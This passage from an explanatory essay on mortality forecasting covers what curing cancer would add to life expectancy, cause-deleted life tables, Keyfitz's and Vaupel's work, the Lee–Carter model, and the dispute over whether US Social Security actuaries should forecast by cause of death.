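Statistics on causes of death already showed signs of the turn. Mortimer Spiegelman, another speaker at the 1967 meeting, presented age-adjusted death rates for white Americans, whose records were the most reliable. Between 1950 and 1965, women's death rate from heart disease had fallen by 17% and from stroke by 22%. Men's death rate from stroke had fallen by 15%, but their rate from heart disease by only 3%. The death rate for white women aged 65 to 74 was 18% lower than in 1950. The stagnation was thus mostly among men, while women's death rates from the diseases that supposedly blocked further progress were already falling.

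Spiegelman was unsure what these numbers meant, though they are easy to pick out now. He thought new drugs for high blood pressure might have reduced strokes, but that doctors might also have become better at telling strokes from other conditions. Hillary Fisher, who contributed to the discussion, was more confident that the drugs had worked. He wrongly expected the decline to slow once they had taken full effect, unless a new breakthrough followed.

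Fisher also extended the recent trend in each cause of death separately and added up the results for adults under 65. The resulting forecast had death rates staying roughly constant for white men aged 45 to 64 and rising by 1% to 2% a year for white women aged 35 to 54. Dividing deaths by cause did not help, because the trend in each cause came from the same few unusual years. This example doesn't settle whether forecasts by cause generally do better than methods that ignore causes, such as the Lee–Carter model.

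Forecasters who knew about medical research would have expected death rates to fall, but mostly for the wrong reasons. When two actuaries consulted eminent doctors and other experts in 1949, all were optimistic about new discoveries, but almost two decades later death rates did not yet reflect them. In 1967 Robert Duncan, who worked for a company that sold annuities to teachers, reported that a senior doctor in the American Medical Association expected large reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease soon. The doctor mentioned laser surgery, immunisation against cancer, artificial hearts and organ transplants. Deaths from heart disease did fall, but these inventions contributed very little.

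The more useful research was in epidemiology. By 1961 the Framingham study, which followed several thousand residents of a Massachusetts town, had linked heart disease to high blood pressure and high cholesterol. The American government published its report on smoking in 1964. The Norwegian actuary Tønnes Ore described an even more suggestive case at the 1967 meeting. During the German occupation, Norwegians had small rations and almost no fat, and death rates in middle and old age, excluding war deaths, dropped considerably. The drop was too fast to be caused by a change in the biology of ageing. A forecaster who took this seriously would have concluded that deaths from chronic disease could fall fast without a cure, though not that Americans would change how they lived.

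A longer data series would probably have helped most. Duncan used one to make the best forecast of the meeting. He said death rates had levelled off before and then resumed their decline, so he preferred to treat the previous fifteen years as a temporary plateau. He also had a commercial reason for caution, since a company that sells annuities loses money when its customers live longer than expected. The American death rate, adjusted to the age structure of 2000, fell by about 1% a year both from 1900 to 1960 and from 1960 to 2024. A forecaster in 1965 who extended the sixty-year average would have come close to the actual total decline.

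Most of the earlier progress had been among the young. If the same forecaster had extended the old trend separately at each age, they would have predicted too little progress among the elderly, and therefore too few pensioners.

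## What curing cancer would add to life expectancy

A complete cure for cancer would probably add only two or three years to life expectancy, even though cancer causes a fifth of American deaths. Such a cure would be the kind of breakthrough that Moriyama had in mind in 1967, and no one could predict from past trends when it might come.

### Removing one cause from a life table

Demographers estimate the effect of a cure with a cause-deleted life table, which is a life table recalculated as if one cause of death did not exist. At each age, they subtract the deaths due to that cause from all deaths and use the remainder to calculate a lower risk of dying. They then calculate life expectancy from these risks in the usual way. The gain from the cure is the increase over ordinary life expectancy.

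The method is standard. The CDC's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) applies it to 33 causes of death. *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates* (Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues, 2026) uses life tables of this kind to study cancer in Spain since 1980.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose cancer caused 20.2% of American deaths at every age in 2024. Without cancer, the yearly risk of dying at 80 would then be 3.7% instead of 4.6%, and the life table would change as follows.

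| | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns per 100,000 who reach 80 | 58,997 | about 65,600 |
| Newborns per 100,000 who reach 90 | about 25,800 | about 33,900 |
| Newborns per 100,000 who reach 100 | 2,116 | about 4,600 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 79.0 | about 81.6 |

Without cancer, all 100,000 people still die, but nearly a third more of them reach 90. Heart disease, dementia and the other remaining causes therefore kill nearly a third more 90-year-olds than before. This is why removing a fifth of the risk of death at every age lengthens the average life by only about 3%. The true gain from curing cancer is probably somewhat higher, because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age than among the very old, and people who die in late middle age lose more years.

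### The Taeuber paradox

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977) that removing cancer from the American death rates of 1964 would add 2.265 years to men's life expectancy. Cancer then caused nearly 18% of deaths.

He named the puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. One could argue that a cure for cancer would reduce deaths by 18%, cancer's share of deaths, or that it would not reduce them at all, because everyone dies eventually and people cured of cancer would die of something else, such as heart disease.

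Keyfitz thought the 18% was right at first but badly misleading in the long run. In the month after a cure arrived, fewer than one in a thousand of the people it saved would die of something else, so total deaths would fall by almost 18%. But the survivors would later reach the ages at which heart disease is common. Once the population had stabilized, its death rate would be only about 3% lower than before.

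The second argument is too strong because it leaves out how long people would live before dying of something else. Tuberculosis and childbirth killed many young adults who would otherwise have lived for decades, so eliminating those deaths lengthened life a great deal. But in Keyfitz's data, people who died of cancer were only about ten years younger than people who died of heart disease.

The American table for 2024 shows where the 3% comes from. If everyone who died had instead lived as long as other people of the same age, they would have gained about 11.6 years on average, or 15% of a life expectancy of 79.0. A cure for cancer would give those years to a fifth of the population, which adds 2.3 years to life expectancy. Another 0.3 years comes from people whom the cure saves more than once, such as a woman who would have died of one cancer at 60 and of another at 80, bringing the total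 to 2.6 years.

Keyfitz summarised this with a number called H:

H = −∫ l(x) ln l(x) dx / ∫ l(x) dx

where l(x) is the share of newborns who survive to age x. If death rates at all ages fall by 1%, life expectancy rises by H%. H would be 1 if the risk of death were the same at every age, and 0 if everyone died on the same birthday. Real populations have moved towards zero as deaths have become concentrated in old age. For American women, H fell from 0.29 in 1930 to 0.16 in 1964.

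H can also be split by cause of death. For each cause, the table gives Keyfitz's figure for the percentage by which American men's life expectancy would rise if 1% of the deaths from that cause were prevented.

| Cause of death | 1930 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Other infectious and parasitic diseases | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis | 0.037 | 0.008 |
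| Cancer | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Diseases of the heart, blood vessels and kidneys | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| All causes | 0.327 | 0.207 |

In 1930, preventing 1% of tuberculosis deaths would have added as much to men's life expectancy as preventing 1% of cancer deaths. By 1964 it would have added about one twenty-fifth as much, because few tuberculosis deaths remained. Keyfitz suggested using such figures to choose between research projects. In 1964, preventing 1% of deaths from heart, blood vessel and kidney disease would have added nearly as much as preventing 3% of cancer deaths.

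### How far a cut in death rates shifts the curve

The Gompertz law gives a quick way to estimate what any cut in death rates is worth. A single cut has the same effect as years of gradual decline, which is to give people of every age the risk that younger people used to face. If death rates at all ages fall by a fraction d, the difference in years is

s = ln(1/(1 − d)) / b

In a country where few people die young, nearly all deaths therefore come about s years later, and life expectancy rises by roughly s.

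The next table compares this formula's results when b is 0.1 with the results of applying the same cuts to the 2024 American life table.

| Cut in death rates at all ages | Years added, by the formula | Years added to the 2024 table |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 | about 3.3 |
| 50% | 6.9 | about 7.8 |
| 90% | 23.0 | about 24 to 34 |

The formula slightly underestimates the gain in life expectancy from moderate cuts in death rates, because American death rates rise by less than 10% per year of age in midlife and the formula leaves out the deaths of children and young adults.

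Large cuts in death rates cause a more serious problem. If death rates fell by 90%, about two-thirds of newborns would reach 100, so the result would depend heavily on death rates after that age, where data are scarce and researchers disagree. The cut would add about 24 years to life expectancy if death rates keep rising by 10% with each year of age after 100, and about 34 years if they stop rising at 100. As the cut approaches 100%, the formula gives a gain that grows without limit, which is correct if no one can die but isn't useful for planning pensions.

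Ending all cancer deaths would lower American death rates by 20.2%, about as much as 22 years of decline at 1% a year. Fifty years of that decline would lower death rates by 39%, while cancer and heart disease together cause 42% of deaths. So a forecaster who extends the American trend of the past century to 2074 already assumes nearly as much progress as curing both diseases would bring. A forecaster who then adds a cancer cure counts it twice, unless other progress would continue at its usual pace as well.

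### Would the people saved be as healthy as everyone else?

A cause-deleted life table assumes that causes of death are independent, so people saved from cancer by a cure would then face the same risks as anyone else their age. The calculation requires this assumption, which *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy* also describes as necessary when applying the method to a different group of causes.

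Death records cannot show whether the assumption is true. Suppose 1,000 people die of cancer at 70. If their hearts were sound and they would otherwise have lived to 85, a cure would have given them fifteen more years. If most of them also had advanced heart disease and would have died by 72, a cure would have given those people two more years at most. Their death certificates could be identical in both cases, because a certificate records the age at which a person died, not the age at which something else would have killed them.

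Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any set of records of when people died and of what, there is a model with independent causes that reproduces the records exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent, though researchers who assumed independence had sometimes been reassured when their model fitted the data well.

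Tsiatis also showed how large the error can be, using an example with two imaginary diseases and age in arbitrary units. People who are prone to one disease are less prone to the other. If the second disease did not exist, 37% of the population would survive to age 10. A statistician who assumed the diseases were independent would calculate 14% when the link between them was weak, and 0.2% when it was stronger. In this example, curing one disease therefore does much more good than the standard method suggests. Tsiatis chose the example for its simple mathematics and did not try to make it realistic.

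Keyfitz thought people saved from cancer would usually be more susceptible to heart disease and other illnesses, so he called his estimates upper limits. With b at 0.1, curing a disease that causes 20% of deaths at every age adds 2.2 years to life expectancy if the people saved are as healthy as everyone else. The gain drops to 1.6 years if they face twice the usual death rate for the rest of their lives, and to 0.9 years if they face five times the usual rate.

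Causes of death can also be linked because one treatment affects several of them. Smokers who quit lower their risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so removing lung cancer from a life table understates how much quitting extends their lives. A treatment that ended cancer deaths and also halved deaths from heart disease would lower American death rates by 31%. By the shift formula, this would add 3.8 years to life expectancy, compared with 2.3 years for ending cancer deaths alone.

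Information about individuals beyond when and how they died can help show how causes of death are linked. Heckman and Honoré (1989) worked out conditions under which this is possible in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, but those conditions are themselves assumptions about how personal characteristics affect each risk. Doctors can also follow patients after successful treatment, although today's cancer survivors may be healthier than the people whom only a future cure could save.

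### Delaying deaths and saving lives repeatedly

Many treatments postpone deaths from a disease without eliminating it, and postponing deaths from a single disease adds even less to life expectancy than curing it would. Suppose the death rate from cancer rises by 10% with each year of age, and a treatment delays every cancer death by five years. People aged 70 would then die of cancer at the rate that people aged 65 did before, which is 39% lower. Since cancer causes about a fifth of deaths, the total death rate would fall by only 8%, and life expectancy would rise by 0.8 years. A treatment that delayed deaths from all causes by five years would raise life expectancy by five years.

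In *Repeated Resuscitation*, James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin (1985) interpret lower death rates as saving some people who would have died under the old rates. Those people then face the same risks as everyone else their age, and may later be saved again.

If death rates at all ages are halved, people are saved from death once each on average, but these reprieves are very unevenly spread. Half the population dies when it would have died before, a quarter gets one reprieve, an eighth gets two, and the remaining eighth gets three or more. That last eighth receives half of all the reprieves, although everyone had the same chance at birth. In general, cutting death rates by a fraction d requires an average of d/(1 − d) reprieves per person, so a 75% cut requires three.

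Saving people from death adds fewer years each time, because they are older each time. At the American death rates of 1980, averting everyone's first death would have added about 12 years to women's life expectancy and a little over 13 to men's. Averting the second would have added another 5.5 years for women and 6.5 for men. The average man would have had to be saved from death five times to reach 100.

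Saving every person's life once used to add many more years to life expectancy than it does now. At 1900 death rates, it would have raised women's life expectancy from 49.1 to 72.6 years. Actual progress had raised it to 77.5 years by 1980, 4.9 years higher.

Schmertmann (2020), in *Revivorship and life lost to mortality*, asked whether the gains ever run out. He started with the death rates of Danish women in 1970, whose life expectancy was 76.3 years, and gave everyone a fixed number of reprieves from death. The first added 11.2 years, the second 5.0, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.6. If death rates followed the Gompertz law after 100, ten reprieves raised life expectancy to about 108 and thirty to about 121. If they levelled off instead, thirty reprieves raised it to about 131. In both versions, life expectancy rises without limit as reprieves are added, because the model has no age that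 nobody can survive. Such an age would set a limit, but neither version can show whether one exists.

Vaupel and Yashin, like Keyfitz, assumed that people saved from death were as healthy as everyone else. They thought it clear that people differ in frailty and that this would change the results. Someone saved from death for the fifth time is unlikely to be in average health, so the gains from later rescues are especially uncertain.

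### Why curing many diseases adds more than the sum of single cures

Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues produced a much larger estimate, calculating that eliminating all ageing-related diseases would add 17.4 years to life expectancy worldwide, raising it above 90 (*Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, *Nature Aging*, September 2026).

The researchers used estimates of the harm done by 304 diseases and injuries in 204 countries. An algorithm sorted these into four groups by the ages at which each does most harm, using no information about their biology. In three of the groups, the harm peaks in infancy, early adulthood or later adulthood. In the fourth, which they call ageing-related, it keeps rising with age. This group includes most heart disease, type 2 diabetes, chronic lung and kidney disease, dementia and some cancers. Other cancers,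 such as ovarian and cervical cancer, fall into the later-adulthood group.

| Group of diseases eliminated | Years added to global life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Infant | 3.3 |
| Early adult | 0.8 |
| Later adult | 1.2 |
| Ageing-related | 17.4 |

A gain of 17.4 years is consistent with the small gains from single cures, because the years gained rise faster than the size of the cut in death rates. By the shift formula, that gain corresponds to a cut of about 82%, while curing cancer alone would cut death rates by about 20%. Suppose that five unrelated diseases each caused a fifth of deaths at every age, and medicine cured them one after another.

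| Diseases cured so far | Death rate, as a share of the original | Years added by the latest cure | Average reprieves per person so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Two | 60% | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| Three | 40% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Four | 20% | 6.9 | 4 |

The fourth cure adds three times as many years as the first, although all the diseases were equally common. When medicine cures only one disease, the other four soon kill the people it saved. After the fourth cure, only one disease remains. For the same reason, adding up single-disease results from cause-deleted life tables understates what several cures would achieve together, as long as the causes are independent.

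The table also shows how Ashwin and colleagues' increasing returns fit together with Vaupel and Yashin's diminishing ones. Later cures add more years each, but they also save people many more times, so the years added per reprieve fall from almost nine for the first cure to less than three for the fourth.

Keyfitz had also written about diminishing returns, but he was comparing past infections, which killed the young, with the diseases that remained.

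Part of the increase in the 2026 study comes from how Ashwin and colleagues measure benefits. Besides life expectancy, they calculate the world's population, weighted by health. On that measure, halving ageing-related disease does 2.2 times as much good by 2050 as reducing it by a quarter, and eliminating it does 5.9 times as much. These diseases disable and kill people at the same ages, so reducing them adds years of life and makes those years healthier. Ashwin, Ellison and Scott (2025), in *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing*, found the same pattern when they estimated what Americans would pay for such improvements. About half of the increasing returns came from this link between health and survival, but returns still increased when the researchers counted only the reduction in deaths.

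The 17.4 years is not a forecast. Ashwin and colleagues say that they did not choose their scenarios to be realistic, and that diseases in the same group need not share a biological cause that medicine could treat. Eliminating the group doesn't produce extremely long lives, because old people would still be exposed to infections and other causes outside it. The calculation also doesn't estimate how fast any of these diseases will decline.

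Keyfitz had already argued that if cancer and heart disease both result from the same ageing of the body's cells, curing one of them may make little difference. He suggested attacking ageing itself, which would reduce many causes of death at once. In the Gompertz law, slower ageing would mean a lower b. If ageing slowed by a tenth from the age of 30, so that b fell from 0.1 to 0.09, death rates would be 26% lower at 60 and 39% lower at 80, and a 30-year-old would gain a little over four years, more than a cure for cancer would add.

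*Longevity Literacy*, from the Stanford Center on Longevity, describes a 2013 simulation by Olshansky and others in which a modest delay in the effects of ageing added only 2.2 years of mostly healthy life, about as much as Keyfitz expected from curing cancer.

Longer life is also weak evidence that ageing has slowed. SciTechDaily's *Scientists say conquering age related diseases could dramatically extend human life* quotes researchers who say that fruit flies often die when their intestines fail, and that treating one such cause of death can lengthen life without slowing ageing in general. They make the same argument about conquering infections in humans. Death rates over the past two centuries fit this view, since the level of the Gompertz curve seems to have changed much more than its slope. A forecaster who expects medicine to lower the slope therefore has almost no past examples for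 estimating how quickly that could happen.

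## Forecasting with and without causes of death

Forecasters who can't tell which diseases medicine will cure next can leave causes of death out of their forecasts. They measure how fast the death rate from all causes has fallen at each age and extend that trend into the future. Most demographers who forecast mortality work this way, while the US Social Security actuaries assume a separate rate of decline for each major cause of death. In the early 2000s, the two methods gave forecasts of American life expectancy in 2070 that differed by about two years.

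### The Lee–Carter model

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published what became the standard method in 1992. It describes all of a country's death rates with one equation:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over all the years in the data. The number k(t) measures the general level of mortality in year t, and b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds when k changes. This b(x) is not the slope b of the Gompertz law.

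To fit the model, a forecaster makes a table of the logarithms of past death rates, with a row for each age and a column for each year, and subtracts each row's average. This leaves numbers that show how far each death rate was above or below its usual level. A calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the list of b's and the list of k's whose products come closest to the whole table. Doubling every b and halving every k would give the same products, so the forecaster makes the b's add up to 1 and the k's add up to 0. Lee and Carter also adjusted each year's k so that the equation gave the actual number of deaths.

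Only k changes over time, so the forecaster has to predict one number per year instead of a hundred. Lee and Carter treated k as a random walk with constant drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t)

where d is the average yearly change and e(t) is a random disturbance. The disturbances accumulate, so the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. The usual estimate of d is the change in k between the first and last years of the data, divided by the number of years between them. If k fell from 50 to −50 over a century, d is −1, whatever happened in between.

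The central forecast for h years after the last year of data, T, is then

m(x,T+h) = m(x,T) · exp(b(x) · d · h)

If d is −1, the death rate falls indefinitely by about 2% a year at ages where b(x) is 0.02 and by about 0.7% a year at ages where b(x) is 0.007.

### What the model assumes about medicine

Extending the equation involves an assumption about medicine, even though the equation has no term for it. In American data going back to 1900, d is an average over a period that includes the arrival of antibiotics, the years after 1954 when death rates were flat, and the fall in heart disease. A forecaster who extends d assumes that future advances of some kind will lower death rates at the same average pace.

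The model also assumes that progress will always be divided among the ages in the same proportions, which is harder to defend. Lee later found that in several rich countries, death rates fell much faster among the young than among the old in the first half of the twentieth century, but fell at similar rates at all ages above about 20 in the second half. A forecaster who used the model in 1950 would have projected little progress for the old, just before their death rates started to fall faster.

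A forecast with fixed proportions also cannot represent a treatment that slows ageing. Suppose death rates have been falling by 1.2% a year at age 50 and by 0.7% a year at age 80. After another 50 years at that pace, they would be 45% lower at 50 but only 30% lower at 80. Death rates would then climb more steeply with age than they do now. If the Gompertz slope between those ages started at 0.10, it would rise to about 0.108. Slower ageing would make the slope flatter, so extending these trends for longer moves the forecast further in the wrong direction.

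The equation also has no term for the year in which people were born. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections*, by Waldron (2005) of the Social Security Administration, describes a British case where this omission mattered. Death rates fell faster for people born between 1925 and 1945 than for those born just before or after, and nobody knew why. When the Government Actuary's Department tested its own method against a version of Lee–Carter, the department's method did better because it could project this faster fall to continue as the group aged.

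### How well the model has forecast

Lee and Timothy Miller tested the model on American data by forecasting 1998 life expectancy from starting years as early as 1945. According to Waldron, the forecasts were usually too low but never wrong by more than two years. That is a good result for forecasts of up to half a century, though it comes from only one country.

A much larger backtest gives a worse result. Clark (2026), in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, made forecasts for 48 national populations from every tenth year, up to 50 years ahead. The table compares four methods on the same 9,507 forecasts of life expectancy.

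| Method | Average error, 1–5 years ahead | Average error, 26–50 years ahead | Average bias, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 1.5 years | 6.0 years | 3.2 years too low |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1.1 years | 6.8 years | 3.5 years too low |
| United Nations method, rebuilt by Clark | 1.1 years | 7.1 years | 3.3 years too high |
| Clark's method | 3.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.1 years too high |

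The Hyndman–Ullah method extends Lee–Carter by allowing several patterns of change across ages instead of one. In the United Nations method, the pace of progress depends on the life expectancy a country has already reached. Clark's method similarly moves each country's death rates along a path estimated from the other 47 countries.

Lee–Carter had the smallest average error over all horizons, at 3.8 years. But its forecasts were too low by 3.2 years on average, and forecasts that were too low accounted for about nine-tenths of its total error. Clark's method was much less biased, but the comparison may favor it because Clark estimated the path from all available years of the other countries' data. These apparently included years after the date of each forecast, which a real forecaster would not have had.

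Clark cites earlier evaluations that trace Lee–Carter's low forecasts to its fixed age pattern. This fits Lee's finding that progress shifted towards the old. It also makes the past bias a limited guide to forecasts made now. Any 50-year forecast that we can already check dates from the mid-1970s or earlier, so the long-range errors come from a period that included this shift. Lee–Carter forecasts made today will be too low for the same reason only if progress at older ages speeds up again.

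Lee–Carter forecasts for men and women can also drift apart when forecasters fit the model to each sex separately. In *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, Clark (2026) made forecasts up to 15 years ahead from six starting dates. Lee–Carter's forecasts of the gap between women's and men's life expectancy were wrong by 1.11 years on average, compared with 0.60 for a model that forecasts both sexes together. The joint model's average error for life expectancy itself was 1.44 years, 17% lower than Lee–Carter's.

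### How Social Security uses causes

*The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) divides the population into five age groups and deaths into six causes: cardiovascular disease, cancer, violence and accidents, respiratory disease, dementia, and all others. For each combination of age group and cause, the Social Security actuaries measure the trend in men's and women's death rates from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 to 2023. In their projections, the rate of change starts at this trend and moves quickly towards a long-run rate that applies from 2050.

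The long-run rates are judgements, and the 2026 report kept those from the year before, so the newest data mainly affect the first decades of the projection. The new data still raised projected death rates slightly above those in the 2025 report. Because pensioners who die sooner cost less, the changes to the mortality projection improved the system's long-run balance by 0.09% of taxable payroll.

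The Social Security Administration's central assumption is that death rates will fall by 0.73% a year, which would leave them 42% lower in 2100 than in 2025. A forecaster who ignored causes of death might instead extend the average decline since 1900, 1% a year, which would leave them 53% lower. By the Gompertz rule of thumb, the difference amounts to about two years of life expectancy in 2100.

Waldron partly attributes the disagreement to professional training. Actuaries usually ask why death rates fell and whether the same thing could happen again, whereas most demographers treat decades of faster or slower decline as fluctuations around a lasting trend. In a survey published in 1998, actuaries expected death rates among Americans over 65 to fall by an average of 0.64% a year after 2020. Demographers expected 0.82% for men and 0.93% for women, but only four demographers responded.

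European governments were as cautious as the American actuaries. According to Waldron, their forecasters all assumed that further gains would become harder to achieve as life expectancy rose. The German projection assumed that nobody who reached 98 would survive the next calendar year.

The Society of Actuaries gives reasons to forecast by cause even if it is no more accurate. Insurers can estimate how much a change in one disease would cost them, and can compare a projection with what medical experts expect. A doctor can judge whether a projected fall in stroke deaths looks plausible, but would have little basis for judging a fall in k.

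### The dispute with the outside panels

Panels of outside experts reviewed the Social Security assumptions in 1999 and 2003, and both recommended faster declines in death rates. Lee made the mortality recommendations for the 1999 panel, and John Wilmoth made them for the 2003 panel. Both were demographers who extrapolated by age, so neither was a neutral judge of the two methods.

The 1999 panel argued that American death rates had fallen at a remarkably steady pace for a century while the main causes of death changed completely. The 2003 panel went further and advised the actuaries to stop projecting causes separately. It objected that the data by cause began only in 1979, too recently to support a 75-year forecast, and that trends in individual causes had varied more than the trend in total mortality. Several diseases often contribute to a single death in old age, so treating causes as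 independent is also unrealistic.

The actuaries told Waldron that they used causes of death to guide their assumptions and check that the assumptions were reasonable, and that they also weighed other considerations in setting the final figures. This answers the criticism that they mechanically extended the past trend for each cause. It also makes their method hard to test, because a good or bad forecast may result more from their judgement than from the data on causes. They did not take the panel's advice, and as of 2026 they still project by cause.

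The forecasts that Waldron collected show how much the choice of method matters.

| Forecast | What the forecasters extended | Year | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, 2004 | Death rates by age and cause | 2070 | 82.7 |
| Panel of 2003 | Death rates by age | 2070 | 84.4 |
| Panel of 1999 | Death rates by age | 2070 | 85.2 |
| Lee and Carter, 1992 | Death rates by age | 2065 | 86.1 |
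| Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002 | Record life expectancy | 2070 | 92.5–101.5 (women) |

The accuracy of past forecasts does not settle the dispute. The next table shows how far Social Security forecasts made in different years were from the actual life expectancy in 2000.

| Year of forecast | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 2.6 years too low | 3.9 years too low |
| 1966 | 3.7 years too low | 3.0 years too low |
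| 1974 | 5.0 years too low | 2.5 years too low |
| 1980 | 1.2 years too low | 1.8 years too high |
| 1990 | 1.4 years too low | 0.5 years too high |
| 2000 | 0.1 years too low | 0.2 years too high |

Lee and Miller concluded that official forecasts since 1950 had larger errors than Lee–Carter forecasts would have had. Waldron points out that official forecasts from 1980 on had much smaller errors and were no longer consistently too low. But these later forecasts could be checked against fewer years of actual deaths, so their errors had less time to grow.

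The actuaries' forecasts fit more recent data better. In 2004 they forecast a life expectancy of 79.5 years in 2030. Lee and Carter's forecast for that year was about 81.8, and Kevin White, who extended the straight-line rise in life expectancy across rich countries, forecast 83.3. Life expectancy in 2024 was 79.0. To reach Lee and Carter's forecast by 2030, it would have to rise by almost half a year annually, and to reach White's, by about 0.7 years. Life expectancy rose more slowly after 2010, which none of these forecasters specifically predicted. The slowdown helped the actuaries' forecast, just as the earlier fall in heart disease had helped the extrapolators'.

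### Why separate causes add up to a gloomier total

Extending the trend for each cause of death separately usually gives a higher future death rate than extending the trend in the total, even if the forecaster makes no pessimistic judgements. The causes that decline most slowly make up a growing share of deaths, so the forecast total declines more and more slowly. Wilmoth examined this effect in 1995, and the 2003 panel cited his work in arguing against the actuaries' method.

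Suppose one group of causes kills 80 people per 10,000 each year and is falling by 3% a year, while another kills 20 and is rising by 1%. The total is 100, and it is initially falling by 0.8 × 3% − 0.2 × 1% = 2.2% a year. With continuous rates of change, the two methods give these results:

| Years from now | Falling causes | Rising causes | Sum of the two | Total extended at its initial 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
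| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 37.8 | 25.7 | 63.5 | 57.7 |
| 50 | 17.9 | 33.0 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
| 75 | 8.4 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 19.2 |

After 50 years, the forecast by cause is about 51 deaths per 10,000 and the forecast from the total is about 33. If the same gap applied at every age, the two forecasts of life expectancy would differ by about four years. After 62 years the forecast by cause starts to rise, because deaths from one group of causes are then increasing faster than deaths from the other are falling.

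The effect is general. If cause i makes up a share s_i of deaths and declines at the rate r_i, the total declines at the rate

r = Σ s_i r_i

and, while each r_i stays constant, r changes over time according to

dr/dt = −Σ s_i (r_i − r)²

The sum of squares can't be negative, so the decline of the total death rate always slows unless every cause declines at the same rate. The more the causes' rates of decline differ, the faster it slows. In the example, the total's rate of decline, r, drops from 2.2% to 0.4% in 50 years.

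The same arithmetic applies when deaths are divided by age. American death rates have fallen much faster among children than among people over 65. If the rate at each age keeps falling at its own pace, older people account for a growing share of the total death rate, and its decline slows. Lee–Carter forecasts therefore have a milder version of the slowdown that the panel criticised in the actuaries' method. This helps explain why the table's forecasts of life expectancy are lowest where forecasters divided deaths most finely and highest where they extrapolated the trend in life expectancy directly, although the forecasters' judgements also differed.

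Which method is right depends on whether trends are steadier for single causes or for the total, and the arithmetic doesn't show this. For the total in the example to fall from 100 to 33 while the falling causes continue on course, the rising causes would have to stop rising and end up at about 15 instead of 33. A forecaster who extends the total is therefore assuming that medicine or changes in behaviour will reverse the rise in those causes, without knowing how.

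American history supports this bet over the long run. If the death rate from each cause had followed a constant trend since 1900, the total death rate would have fallen more and more slowly. Instead, it fell about as fast after 1960 as before, because deaths from heart disease, which had blocked progress in the 1950s, began to decline. But the slower fall since 1979 shows that a new decline does not always begin soon enough to keep the total falling at the same pace.

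### Smoking as an exception

Data on causes of death can improve a forecast when there is evidence that a trend is about to change. Bongaarts (2014), in *Trends in causes of death in low-mortality countries*, concluded that accounting for smoking can improve forecasts in this way, but that accounting for medical causes such as heart disease or cancer probably does not. Trends in those medical causes had changed abruptly before, so extending each one into the future was unlikely to make the forecast more accurate. The study covered 15 rich countries between 1955 and 2010, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds flaws in mortality projections* (2014).

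Forecasters can partly predict the rise and later fall in smoking deaths from people's smoking histories. The rise also makes the fall in deaths from other causes harder to see in the total death rate. Suppose that over 30 years, deaths unrelated to smoking fell from 100 to 74 per 10,000, or 1% a year, while smoking deaths rose from 5 to 25. The total then fell only from 105 to 99. Extending that trend for another 30 years gives about 93 deaths per 10,000.

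A forecaster who separates smoking deaths from other deaths extends only the trend in other deaths, which gives 55. The total is then 80 if smoking deaths stay at 25, or 65 if people's smoking histories imply a fall to 10. Separating the causes made the forecast more pessimistic in Wilmoth's example, but here it makes the forecast more optimistic because the forecaster has a reason not to extend the rise in smoking deaths.

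Bongaarts found that smoking deaths had already levelled off or fallen, which was speeding up the rise in life expectancy. He therefore thought most official projections were too pessimistic. In the Netherlands, life expectancy has followed a straighter line when smoking deaths are excluded, and forecasts based on that line depend less on which past years the forecaster uses.

The adjustment can only be made once, since smoking deaths cannot fall below zero. It also doesn't help with diseases that have no early signal comparable to cigarette sales. Bongaarts therefore advises correcting for smoking, the one trend whose future is partly predictable, and extrapolating the other causes together. Life expectancy in several rich countries has risen more slowly since his data ended, contrary to his expectation of faster gains, but he could still be right about smoking if other causes slowed the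 rise.

### Making the causes add up

Forecasts made separately for each cause of death may also fail to add up to the forecaster's own total. *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework* (Nigri, Shang and Ungolo, 2026) presents a model that avoids this problem. It models the total death rate at each age and the share of deaths due to each of six groups of causes, then multiplies the total by each share to get the death rate from that cause. Because the shares must sum to one, the rates for the causes always add up to the total.

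The researchers fitted the model to about twenty years of data from the United States and France, then compared its forecasts with the next 15 years of data, ending in 2023 for the United States and 2022 for France. One version of the model uses the Lee–Carter equation for the total and makes the shares depend on the same k. Its forecasts of total death rates were 21% to 39% better than those of the ordinary Lee–Carter model for both sexes in both countries, measured by root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

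The results for single causes were mixed. For example, fitting a separate Lee–Carter model to each cause worked better than the consistent model for deaths from infection among American men. But for the group of all remaining causes in the United States, the separate models' errors were about three times as large as the consistent model's for women and four times as large for men.

Nigri and colleagues also tried a version that extends the latest slope of the overall trend. It did reasonably well for Americans, but for French women its error was 38 times that of the Lee–Carter version. Making the forecasts for each cause add up to the total does not make them accurate if the total is wrong.

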